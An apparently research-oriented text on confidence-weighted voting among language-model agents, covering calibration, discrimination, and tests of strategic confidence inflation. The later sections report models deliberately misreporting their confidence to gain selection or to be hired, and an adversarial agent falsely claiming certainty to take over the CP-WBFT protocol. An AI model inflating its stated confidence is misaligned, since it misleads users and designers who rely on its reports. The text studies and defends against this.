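The agent in the example got three of its five 0.9-confidence answers right and three of the other five, so its high-confidence answers were no more likely to be right than its low-confidence ones. Correcting its 0.9 to 0.6 would remove most of the ECE but would not help a vote give more weight to the agent's better answers.

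The ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is called discrimination. One common measure takes every pair of one right and one wrong answer, and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The Brier score reflects both properties, and when every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence it splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar a(1-\bar a) \;+\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2$$

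where $\bar a$ is the overall accuracy. The first term depends only on how often the agent is right. The middle term penalises miscalibration, and the last rewards discrimination. For the example, the sum is $0.240 + 0.046 - 0.003$.

Two other agents with the same six right answers show how far apart calibration and discrimination can be.

| Agent | ECE | Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
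|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 0.17 | 0.283 | 52% |
| States 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.240 | 50% |
| States 0.99 when right and 0.97 when wrong | 0.39 | 0.376 | 100% |

The last agent has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, but it is potentially the most valuable member of a vote. A designer who noticed the pattern could trust every answer given at 0.99 and discard every answer given at 0.97. The agent that always states 0.6 has a perfect ECE, but its reports give no information beyond its overall accuracy, so a good ECE alone does not justify weighting by confidence. Elahi and Di Eugenio note that corrections that preserve the order of an agent's reports barely change its discrimination. A designer should therefore measure discrimination before working on calibration.

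### How far stated confidence exceeds accuracy

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both properties in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows the results when each copy revised its own answer twice without seeing the others' answers. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task | Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Excess | Right minus wrong answers |
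|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 54.0 | 43.7 | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 97.9 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 32.2 | 56.0 | 9.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5 | 62.2 | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 98.2 | 63.5 | 34.7 | 2.5 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.9 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 3.1 |

The last column, the difference between the average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, is small in every row. In the first round, before any revision, between 78.5% and 95.6% of each model's reports were exactly 100, and the correlation between confidence and being right ranged from 0.02 to 0.17. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten copies reported the same number, so weighting their votes by confidence gives the same result as a majority vote.

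Ministral's confidence was about 98 on both tasks, but it was right 64% of the time on the science questions and 37% of the time on the arithmetic. A correction learned on the science questions would therefore leave it badly overconfident on the arithmetic.

When copies of a model read each other's answers, excess confidence grew or shrank depending on the model and task, but discrimination, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, fell in all six cases. On MMLU-Hard, it dropped from 4.2 points to 1.4 for Qwen and from 2.5 to 0.5 for Ministral. Designers who weight votes by confidence should therefore collect confidence scores before any discussion.

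These results come from small models on tests chosen for difficulty, so the excess is larger than it would be on easier questions. Stronger models may do better, but there is little evidence for this. In the MMLU-Pro records described earlier, the excess was smaller, about 24 points, but the confidence values were just as crowded near 100.

On long tasks, the timing of an agent's confidence report also matters. Lin and colleagues recorded four models over tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task. A vote among such agents therefore needs a calibration check when they submit their answers.

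### Confidence that rises under opposition

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured overconfidence without an answer key. They ran 60 policy debates between ten of the most capable models then available, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Exactly one side wins, so the two ratings should add up to 100 and the average over all debaters should be 50, however skilled the models are.

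The debaters' average confidence was 72.9 after the opening speeches, which they wrote before seeing any opposing argument. It rose to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with confidence of 75 or above. Hearing the other side can reasonably make one debater more confident, but it should then make the opponent less confident by the same amount, so the whole average increase was error.

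Differences in skill cannot explain this, because the pattern persisted when models debated copies of themselves. Their average confidence rose from 64.1 to 75.2. Telling them that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered the opening average to 50.0, but it still rose to 57.1 by the end. Models trained for extended reasoning were not visibly better than ordinary chat models.

The ratings were private, so models had no motive to bluff an opponent, and the result is mostly evidence of honest overconfidence. It is less direct evidence about voting, because winning a debate is different from having the right answer. The prompt also asked models to think of their ratings as dollar bets, so some may have reported how much they would stake instead of a probability. I still expect agents that defend their answers over several rounds to become more confident than the arguments justify.

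The same logic gives a cheap check on an ordinary vote. Two agents can give different answers only if at least one of them is wrong, so

$$P(\text{disagree}) \le (1-p_1) + (1-p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their accuracies. This holds for any number of options and does not require independent errors. If two agents each state 0.9 on average but disagree on more than 20% of a large set of questions, at least one of them is overconfident. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B stated at least 97.6 on average in Bertalanič and Fortuna's first round, which would allow two copies to disagree on fewer than 5% of questions. A consensus of 58.4% on GSM-Hard implies much more disagreement than that. The check can't clear an agent, however, because two agents that make the same mistakes will agree.

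### What honest miscalibration costs a vote

The three independent agents from the earlier example are right on 90%, 60% and 60% of two-option questions, so their correct log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong agent outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches its answer and is right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a majority vote.

Now suppose that all three agents report their beliefs honestly, but the strong agent mistakenly states 0.7, one weak agent states 0.95 and the other states 0.6. The weights become 0.85, 2.94 and 0.41. The overconfident weak agent outweighs the other two combined, so it decides every question and the group's accuracy falls to 60%, which is 19.2 points lower than if the confidences were ignored.

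The table shows the group's accuracy for other reports from the overconfident agent, with the third agent always stating 0.6.

| Overconfident agent states | Strong agent states 0.9 | Strong agent states 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 79.2% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 79.2% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 60% |

One overconfident weak agent reporting 0.95 is enough to reduce the group's accuracy, whatever confidence the strong agent states. The strong agent's underconfidence makes the group more fragile, because a weak agent can then decide the vote alone by reporting about 0.78 instead of about 0.93. Summing the confidences would give 79.2% accuracy throughout the table, since no agent could outweigh the other two.

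Overconfidence that all agents share can leave the result unchanged. If each of the three agents doubled its correct log-odds, they would state 0.988, 0.692 and 0.692. All the weights would double and the same answers would win, although the group would overstate its confidence. Overconfidence does damage when it differs between agents. In the GSM-Hard figures above, Ministral's average report of 97.9 corresponds to a log-odds weight of 3.84, and Qwen's 97.7 to 3.75. In a mixed vote at those averages, Ministral, which was right 37% of the time, would slightly outweigh Qwen, which was right 54% of the time.

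### Comparing confidences across models

Elahi and Di Eugenio corrected each model's reported confidence against past answers before the vote and concluded that confidences are still "not comparable across models and tasks". They tested fourteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in six pairs for each of five benchmarks. Two benchmarks covered question answering, two covered recognising an author's stance, and one covered detecting hate speech. Each model answered alone and again after reading its partner's reasoning. The correction used between 195 and 2,354 held-out questions, depending on the benchmark.

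Their evidence for the remaining mismatch is a set of plots in which two models' corrected confidences occupy different ranges. They do not measure its size. If the correction were exact, 0.8 would mean an 80% chance of being right for either model. Different ranges can then mean that one model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and log-odds weights already treat the two models appropriately in that case. But a correction fitted on a couple of hundred questions is only approximate, and a model's errors change with the type of question. Both would leave a real mismatch.

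Their remedy was to learn an additional weight for each model at each stage and multiply its log-odds by it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{(i,s):\,\hat y_{i,s}=y} w_{i,s}\,\ln\frac{c_{i,s}}{1-c_{i,s}}$$

where $i$ is the model and $s$ is the stage, before or after the exchange. With stated confidences, this vote beat the best single model by 1.4 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and by 4.2 points on college-level MMLU, but lost 0.3 points on one of the stance tasks. The measure was F1, which balances false alarms against misses. Debate without confidence lost between 3.3 and 8.4 points on four of the benchmarks and gained 4.4 on MMLU. The improvement was statistically significant over the best single model and both plain forms of debate in 16 of the 30 pairs.

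These gains do not show how much of the problem came from confidences not being comparable, because the learned weights also correct for the dependence between a model's answers before and after it reads its partner's reasoning. That correction would be necessary even if the confidences were perfect.

Calibration does not always help. Elahi and Di Eugenio found that it often raised F1, but in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), switching it off did not consistently lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. The 2025 paper also measured how often the correct agent was the more confident one when agents disagreed, and found that raw confidences often failed to identify the agent that knew more. This measure suits confidence-weighted voting because it tests the comparison between agents that decides the vote, and a designer can compute it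 from the same labelled questions as the ECE.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained the models instead of correcting their reports afterwards. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in teams of five copies that debated for five rounds. Each copy gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10, then saw the others' answers and confidences before revising. Reinforcement learning rewarded a copy for answering correctly and for stating high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, so the models could learn both to report confidence and to respond to it.

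Their theoretical argument builds on an earlier result about debate without confidence. In a simplified model where each agent adds up the answers it sees, the expected belief in the right answer does not change from round to round. That belief rises if agents give more weight to more confident answers and confidence is positively correlated with correctness. Bertalanič and Fortuna's first-round correlation for untrained Llama-3.1-8B was 0.024, not statistically different from zero, so training has to create most of the correlation.

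Across six benchmarks, the trained debate beat a majority vote over single answers by an average of 1.25 points for Qwen and 2.47 for Llama. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions absent from the training data, where Llama went from 29.0% to 35.2%. On one benchmark Llama was 0.1 points worse. Before training, debate had been worse than majority voting on four of the six benchmarks for Qwen and on five for Llama.

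Some of this improvement comes from training the models to combine answers. Zhu and colleagues also trained a version without the confidence reward, and started both versions from a deliberately varied set of answers. The confidence reward added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama over that version. The main results measure accuracy, not calibration error, so they do not show how well calibrated the trained models became. Each team also consisted of five copies of one model, and the gains may not carry over to a vote among different models, where one agent's 8 out of 10 can mean something different from another's.

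## Finding out whether agents inflate when confidence brings influence

A designer cannot tell honest overconfidence from inflation from a log of past answers, so they have to change what the agent gains by reporting high confidence and keep everything else the same.

### Asking for the same confidence twice

The test has three steps:

1. The agent answers a question and states its confidence. The prompt mentions no reward. The designer then fixes the answer and any evidence the agent collected, so that neither can change.
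2. In a new conversation, the designer shows the agent its own answer and asks how likely it is to be right, again without mentioning a reward.
3. In another new conversation, the designer asks about the same answer, but adds that the system will select the most confident agents and that selection earns them a stated benefit.

Inflation is the confidence stated in step 3 minus the confidence stated in step 2, averaged over many questions. The designer can measure it without knowing which answers are right, because the answer, and therefore its accuracy, is the same in both steps. With an answer key, the designer can also measure honest overconfidence, which is the average confidence in step 2 minus the share of answers that are right. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of 0.75 in step 2 and 0.9 in step 3 is overconfident by 0.15 and inflates by another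 0.15.

Step 2 is needed because models often give a different number when asked again. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a second neutral report differed from the first by 0.185 on average. Without step 2, a designer would mistake some of this variation for an effect of the reward.

For the neutral question, a designer could adapt the prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The prompt shows the model a question, the options and the model's earlier answer, and asks for one of ten verbal confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top level covers everything from 0.9 to 1.0, which is too coarse for a vote with log-odds weights. An agent that raised its stated confidence from 0.91 to 0.99 would roughly double its weight without changing level, so the designer should ask for a number instead.

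The prompts in steps 2 and 3 should also match in tone. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that approval, criticism and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. A passage about rewards could have the same effect even if the model isn't trying to earn the reward. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) provides a good template. Two prompts ask for the same probability about a patient in the same words, and one adds a passage announcing how the researchers will score the answer. A stricter control would offer the same benefit in both prompts but award it by lottery in one. Any remaining difference in stated confidence would then come from the chance to earn the benefit with a higher number.

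The test can miss inflation in agents that are already near the maximum. An agent that states 0.97 without a reward can add at most 0.03. The MMLU-Pro records described earlier would leave almost no room for a shift, because average confidence was above 97 out of 100 even on wrong answers. Designers should include questions on which the agent states low confidence without a reward. If the vote uses log-odds weights, they should also measure the shift in voting weight, because a small rise in confidence near the maximum can change the weight a lot.

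### Six agents competing for two places

Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this test in October 2026 on 200 web-search queries. Six agents worked on each query: two copies of Qwen3-8B, two of Qwen3-4B and two of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent proposed documents and stated how likely they were to be relevant. The system forwarded the documents from the two most confident agents.

The researchers fixed each agent's documents, evidence and first confidence, then asked for its confidence again using three different prompts. The first was neutral. The second offered a benefit for being one of the two selected agents. The third offered the same benefit but added a score based on the Brier score, so that agents lost points for inaccurate confidence. The researchers call the experiment calculator-free because the agents had no tool for working out which confidence report would maximize their reward.

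| Condition | Average shift from the neutral report (95% interval) | Average distance from the first confidence | Excluded agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.185 | 0% |
| Selection benefit | +0.218 (0.196 to 0.249) | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection benefit and Brier penalty | +0.070 (0.053 to 0.088) | 0.225 | 51.6% |

The last column shows how many of the agents whose first confidence was too low for selection then reported a number above the cutoff. This must be the cutoff set by the first reports, because with only two places, 95.8% of the excluded agents could not all have cleared a cutoff set by the later reports.

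The benefit of being selected raised average reported confidence by 0.218, and nearly every agent that would otherwise have been excluded reported enough confidence to be selected. The Brier penalty removed about two thirds of the increase but only about half of the cutoff crossings. An agent just below the cutoff can gain the whole benefit with a small exaggeration that barely worsens its Brier score, so Zhou and colleagues propose a payment that also cancels the benefit of being selected.

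The shift of 0.218 measures the effect of the benefit well, but it doesn't show how far the agents moved from their first confidence. The researchers report the size of the neutral drift but not its direction. No excluded agent crossed the cutoff in the neutral condition, which suggests that much of the drift was downward. With the selection benefit, the average report was about 0.03 above the first confidence if all the drift was downward, or about 0.22 above if the drift was balanced. The test's conclusion holds either way, because the two prompts produced different numbers for the same documents, but a designer should record the direction of the drift.

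Agents may inflate their confidence more when they can calculate the payoffs. In a separate test, the researchers gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of every possible report. With the selection benefit and the Brier penalty both in place, 75.3% of excluded agents crossed the cutoff, compared with 51.6% without the tool. Agents in real systems can often run code, so the 51.6% figure may understate how often they would cross the cutoff.

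In the same work, the researchers estimated how much full inflation would lower ranking quality by replacing the models' choices with software that always picked the report with the highest payoff. Selecting on the agents' first confidences gave a ranking quality of 0.453, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top five documents. Selecting on the payoff-maximising reports lowered it to 0.274. These figures describe perfectly strategic agents, not the behaviour of the three models. The breakdown by model also comes from this software replay, so it can't show whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro inflates more than the two smaller models.

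### What carries over from selection to voting

In this experiment the system selected agents using a cutoff and never held a vote. A cutoff gives an agent a clear target, because reporting a number just above it is enough to be selected. In a vote, an agent benefits only if its answer wins, which depends on the other agents' answers, and it usually can't see those. An agent that sides with a large majority gains nothing by inflating, and under summed confidence an agent that opposes a large majority can't win however much confidence it reports. The 95.8% figure therefore does not predict how often inflation would overturn a vote.

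The result applies most directly to the rule that follows the single most confident agent, because that rule also selects agents, but for one place instead of two. For the other rules, the size of the shift matters. An average shift would raise an honest 0.7 to about 0.92. Under log-odds weights or the linear pool, an agent stating 0.92 would outvote two honest opponents at 0.7, but not three. Under the highest-average rule, it would beat any number of them.

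These calculations assume that one agent inflates and the others stay honest. If every agent faces the same incentive, as in the experiment, they may all raise their reported confidence. The damage then comes mainly from the reports becoming too similar to separate good answers from bad ones, rather than from one agent taking over the vote.

### The Confidence Game

Also in October 2026, Arghal and colleagues studied a single agent that wants a user to hire it. In each of their model's two rounds, the user can do a task herself or delegate it to the agent. In the version they used for their experiments, a completed task is worth 1.00 to her. Doing it herself takes effort worth 0.50 and always succeeds, while delegating carries a fee of 0.10 and may fail. Delegating is therefore worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.60.

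The agent knows whether the task is easy for it, with a 0.85 chance of success, or hard, with a 0.15 chance. It reports one of those two numbers. It keeps the fee whether or not it succeeds, so a strategic agent always wants the user to delegate. The user does not know whether the agent is honest, or how many of its tasks are easy. She sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round, meaning that it cannot last once both sides act in their own interest. This is because a user who expects honesty blames failures on bad luck. She expects 15% of tasks reported at 0.85 to fail, whichever kind of agent she has hired, so a strategic agent can report 0.85 on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when the task fails.

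If the user instead expects some bluffing, a failure damages the agent's reputation. How much the agent bluffs then depends on how much she trusts it. If her trust would survive one failure, the agent bluffs on every hard task. If one failure would end her trust but a success would keep it, the agent bluffs on every hard task only if it puts enough weight on the first round's fee (more than 46% with the figures above). A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. An agent that expects to fail may also underclaim to avoid being hired, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest.

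The proof assumes that the user can check at most one outcome against the agent's claims. A designer who runs a vote on questions with known answers has better evidence. If answers given with 0.85 confidence are right 40% of the time over several hundred questions, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. The designer can also grade the answers that lost the vote, whereas the user never learns how the agent would have done on a task she kept for herself. The theorem is therefore most relevant to votes where nobody checks the answers afterwards.

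### A model that knows its chance of success

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. The prompt told the model its true chance of success on the task, so its belief was known and a false report could not be due to misjudgement. The test above is weaker in this respect because its neutral report only approximates the agent's belief.

The researchers varied the user's trust in the agent's honesty, her trust in its ability and the weight on the first round, which gave 100 settings. In each setting, they collected 20 reports on an easy task and 20 on a hard task. The model reported the high number on 98.3% of easy tasks and on 56.0% of hard ones, where its chance of success was 15%. It overclaimed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 settings.

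The prompt pushed the model towards this behaviour. It explained that a strategic agent's report need not match its true chance of success, and then told the model "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY". The 56% therefore shows how often the model misreported while playing a role that allowed it, and it still told the truth on the other 44% of hard tasks. The rate also depended heavily on the wording. It was 56% when the prompt made the model write down its expected payoff for each report before choosing, and between 62% and 86% with four other versions. The highest rate came from the version with the least information about how the user decides. A designer who runs such a test should use the wording of the real system.

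The model overclaimed less than theory predicts partly because it misjudged the user. In settings where a strategic agent should, in theory, overclaim every time, the model did so 71.6% of the time. In settings where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at about 68% on average. A model that predicted the user's behaviour more accurately might have overclaimed more.

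### The same incentive on real questions

In a second experiment, the same model estimated its own chance of being right on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Arghal and colleagues gave it the questions once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence, and once as the first round of the game. The results cover 1,088 pairs of responses to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
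|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers stated at 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| Reports that are multiples of 0.1 | 10% | 94% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy widened mostly because accuracy fell. Stated confidence rose by less than 0.04 on average, so an agent that would state 0.65 outside the game would state about 0.69 in it, not the 0.75 that the wider gap might suggest. The model answered each question afresh in the game, and its answers got worse. The researchers could not identify why. They tried a shorter prompt, a higher response-length limit, and a version without the instruction to reason first, and accuracy fell each time. This is a good reason to fix the answer before testing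 for inflation, as Zhou and colleagues did.

The model's confidence rose only slightly on average in the game, but it rose much more on the questions the model found hard. When its plain confidence was below 0.6, it reported 0.6 or more in the game 65% of the time. Most of its other reports were already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. A designer who looks only at the average shift could miss that an agent inflates most on the answers that deserve the least weight.

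The change in the distribution of reports would harm a vote most. In the game, 56% of reports were exactly 1.0, where log-odds weights are infinite, so the weights would need a cap. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers also halved, and recalibration cannot restore it.

### How much inflation costs the user

The Confidence Game measures what overclaiming costs the user. It defines the gains from delegation as what she would earn with an honest agent minus what she would earn by doing every task herself. Delegating an easy task earns her 0.75 on average (0.85 minus the fee) instead of 0.50, a gain of 0.25. Delegating a hard task earns her 0.05, which is 0.45 less than doing it herself, so one successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two easy tasks.

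If half of an agent's tasks are easy and it overclaims at the measured rates, a user who believes its reports gains about 0.123 per task from the easy ones and loses about 0.126 from the hard ones. She ends up no better off than without the agent, whereas an honest agent would have left her better off by 0.125 per task.

Arghal and colleagues did this calculation over both rounds and all 100 settings, with some agents honest and some strategic. A user who takes reports at face value loses 68% of the gains from delegation, and up to 85% with the other versions of the prompt. About 71% of the 68% loss remains even for a user who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff, because she still can't tell which high reports are false. The other 29% comes from trusting the reports too much, and a suitably sceptical user could recover it.

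The 68% figure was calculated from measured reports, not from an experiment with users. The researchers measured the model's behaviour only in the first round and assumed that strategic agents always overclaim in the second, which accounts for 66% of the loss. They also applied a high-ability agent's rates to low-ability agents, although the model overclaimed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt gave it low ability. The figure also depends on the prices in the game, and the loss would be smaller if failures on hard tasks cost the user less.

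The loss in a vote would be different because several agents contribute, and one false report may change nothing. But here too, only part of the loss would be recoverable. A designer who knows that agents overclaim can discount all their reports, but can't tell which claims of 1.0 are justified.

### When the prompt does not offer a benefit

In both experiments, the prompt stated the agent's payoff. Most voting systems don't do this, so it matters whether agents inflate their confidence without being offered a reward, and the evidence that they do is weak.

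An agent could in principle inflate a public confidence rating to bluff its opponent. Prasad and Nguyen found no sign of this when they repeated their debates between copies of the same model with the ratings visible to both debaters. The average opening rating was 63.5 when ratings were public and 64.1 when they were private, a difference that was not statistically significant. Ratings also rose by about the same amount over the debate in both conditions. However, the prompt offered no reward for a high rating, and the models were from 2025 or earlier.

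Telling agents to compete can make them exaggerate even when the prompt does not mention confidence scores. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) compared ordinary debates with debates in which the prompt told the agents to compete. Agents showed only a little puffery, meaning exaggerated self-praise, in the ordinary debates and markedly more under competition, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers measured the tone of the arguments, so the result doesn't show that stated probabilities would rise too, but it suggests that designers should avoid competitive language in voting agents' prompts.

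Other results suggest that models often ignore the payoffs in a prompt. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. They raised the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question. Their stated confidence did not change much either.

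The steady confidence in this experiment is not evidence against inflation, because the penalty depended only on the answer and an agent had nothing to gain by changing its reported confidence. The failure to decline questions is more relevant, because it shows models missing an obvious way to improve their score. If models are generally this unresponsive, the large shifts in the other two experiments may have come from prompts that linked the reported number directly to a reward. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found more responsive behaviour in models choosing whether to accept contracts. Their decisions were roughly rational given their own reported chances of success. The two setups differ in more than one way, so it is not clear which better describes an agent in a vote.

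A reward can also make confidence more useful. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked a fictional currency on their answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with the smallest bets were much less reliable. A model loses its stake when it is wrong, so betting heavily on a weak answer is a poor strategy. The incentive to inflate arises when agents are rewarded for being selected or gaining influence, whether or not their answers are right.

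Some models inflate their confidence substantially when a prompt explains that reporting a higher number is rewarded, but the two experiments that show this cover only four models, and neither involves a vote. There is little evidence so far that agents inflate their confidence when nothing in the prompt rewards it.

### Running the test on a voting panel

A designer can adapt the test by replacing the selection benefit with the incentive that the vote might create. The prompt would state that each answer's weight depends on its confidence and that the agent benefits if its answer wins. A further condition should use the live system's prompt unchanged. If that prompt asks agents to defend their answers or be persuasive, any rise in confidence above the neutral report would be inflation that no explicit reward caused.

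The test needs a modest number of queries. Zhou and colleagues measured the shift of 0.070 with a margin of about 0.018, using 200 queries and six agents. With 50 queries the margin would be about twice as large, still small enough to distinguish that shift from zero. Designers should resample whole queries when they calculate the margin, because the six reports on one query are not independent.

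The test is much less reliable for agents that other people own. An owner who profits from selection can put an instruction to sound certain in a hidden prompt, which still applies when the designer asks the neutral question. The agent then reports 0.95 in both steps, so its shift is zero and its overconfidence looks honest. For such agents, the designer has to compare stated confidence with results on questions whose answers the owner can't know in advance. That comparison measures how much the agent overclaims, but it doesn't reveal the motive.

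## Testing a vote with an agent that always claims certainty

A designer can measure how much confidence inflation would harm a vote by adding an agent that gives weak answers and always claims a confidence of 1.0. This test is useful because few designers can be sure that none of their agents will inflate its confidence.

### The procedure

1. Collect several hundred questions with known answers, including many on which the honest agents disagree. Questions that every honest agent gets right expose only the most fragile rules.
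2. Ask each honest agent separately for its answer and confidence, and store both.
3. Ask a weaker model the same questions in the same way. This is the planted agent. Store its answers and honest confidences, then make a copy of its records in which every confidence is 1.0.
4. Run the vote on the stored records twice, once with the planted agent's honest confidences and once with the copy. Only the confidences differ, so any drop in accuracy is the cost of the false claims.
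5. Calculate the accuracy of a plain majority vote on the same answers, and of the best single agent. Choose the best agent on a different set of questions, because choosing it on the test questions would flatter it.
6. If the agents see each other's answers before voting, repeat the test live. Stored answers can't react to a claim of 1.0.

For example, suppose three honest agents and one planted agent answer questions with two options, and all of them err independently. Each honest agent is right 90% of the time on a random half of the questions and 60% of the time on the rest, and it states these probabilities as its confidence. The planted agent guesses, so its honest confidence would be 0.5. The log-odds vote caps reported confidence at 0.99, and the majority vote breaks ties at random.

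| Method | Planted agent states 0.5 | Planted agent states 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 77.3% | 77.3% |
| Best single agent | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Summed confidence | 86.4% | 76.3% |
| Log-odds weights | 88.4% | 63.6% |

When all agents report their confidence honestly, both weighted votes beat the majority vote by at least nine points. When one agent always claims certainty, summed confidence does slightly worse than the majority vote, and log-odds weights do much worse than a single honest agent. A designer who tested only honest agents would choose log-odds weights, the rule that loses the most when an agent makes false claims.

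A planted agent that guesses represents an inflator. For a harsher test, the designer can represent an adversary by planting an agent that always answers wrongly. In the example, this agent would reduce accuracy to 63.3% with majority voting, 54.3% with summed confidence and 27.3% with log-odds weights. A designer should run both tests because they measure different things.

A designer can also use the stored records to check, with little computation, whether the honest confidences are useful. Stan and Napoletano shuffled the reported confidences across all 4,500 of their records to confirm that their own method, which ignores confidence, gave exactly the same results. A designer can run the same test on a vote that does use confidence. If shuffling doesn't lower its accuracy, the confidences contribute nothing and only let an agent gain influence by inflating its own.

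### How CP-WBFT works

The most detailed published test of this kind concerns CP-WBFT, a protocol by Zheng and colleagues. Its name refers to Byzantine faults, the term in distributed computing for failures in which a component may behave in any way, including sending false messages. Classical protocols can reach agreement only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty, and CP-WBFT uses confidence to try to tolerate more.

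It runs in three steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and states a confidence from 0.00 to 1.00. The prompt describes five bands, from very uncertain to completely certain, and asks for an honest assessment. (A second version reads the confidence from the model's internal states instead.)
2. Each agent compares its confidence with those of its neighbours, the agents it can exchange messages with. If a neighbour is more confident, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
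3. The group applies the highest-average-confidence rule, with the number of supporters as the tie-breaker.

The second step makes a false claim of certainty much more powerful than it would be under the averaging rule alone. Suppose seven agents can all see each other. Four answer A with confidences of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85, two answer C with 0.7, and an adversary answers B with 1.0. If each agent copies its most confident neighbour, all six honest agents switch to B, leaving only one answer for the third step to choose from. This would happen even if the honest agents had reported 0.99. A would have remained an option if a single honest agent had reported 1.0 for it, because agents switch only to an answer with strictly higher confidence.

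### Good results on ten questions per task

Zheng and colleagues tested teams of seven agents, six of which they labelled Byzantine. They used ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. In the version with stated confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the Byzantine agents were GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, average accuracy in a fully connected team rose from 70% to 90% after the protocol ran. In a star network, where agents communicate only through a hub, average accuracy rose from 61.4% to 100% when the hub was the stronger model and from 67.1% to 68.6% when it was a weaker one. The version that reads internal states used two Llama models and raised average accuracy in fully connected teams from 14.3%, meaning only the honest agent was right, to 100%.

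These results depend on the weaker agents reporting their confidence honestly. The Byzantine agents were asked for an honest assessment, just as the strong agent was, and were not told to lie. They therefore represent less capable agents rather than the adversaries that protocols of this type are designed to handle.

The six weaker agents were also not very faulty on GSM8K. All seven agents averaged 70% accuracy, so if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the other six averaged about 65%. With independent errors, a plain majority vote would have been right on at least 88% of questions. CP-WBFT's group answer was right on nine of the ten questions, so this test can't show that it beats counting votes.

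A pilot experiment in the same work provides a better comparison. It used the same questions and models, but the agents read each other's answers and revised their own without stating confidence. In fully connected teams, the group answered nine of the ten GSM8K questions correctly both in the pilot and with CP-WBFT's stated confidences. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, it was right on eight of ten in the pilot and three of ten with stated confidence. But in the six other networks, stated confidence raised the GSM8K score by one to three questions out of ten.

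The wording of the XSTest prompt may explain part of the poor result. Each agent had to rate how sure it was that it should answer the question, not how sure it was that its answer was right. Averaging these ratings doesn't produce a confidence-weighted vote in the usual sense.

### The same protocol against a false 1.0

Lee and colleagues reran CP-WBFT with an agent that lies. Most of their teams had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary, and communicated for six rounds. The adversary repeated a stored answer that a weak model had given to an unrelated query, and claimed a confidence of 1.0.

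Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of fully connected teams before and after communication. The last column shows Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), the alternative that Lee and colleagues propose.

| Test | Strong model | All seven agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 85.0% → 13.3% | 83.3% → 83.3% |
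| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |
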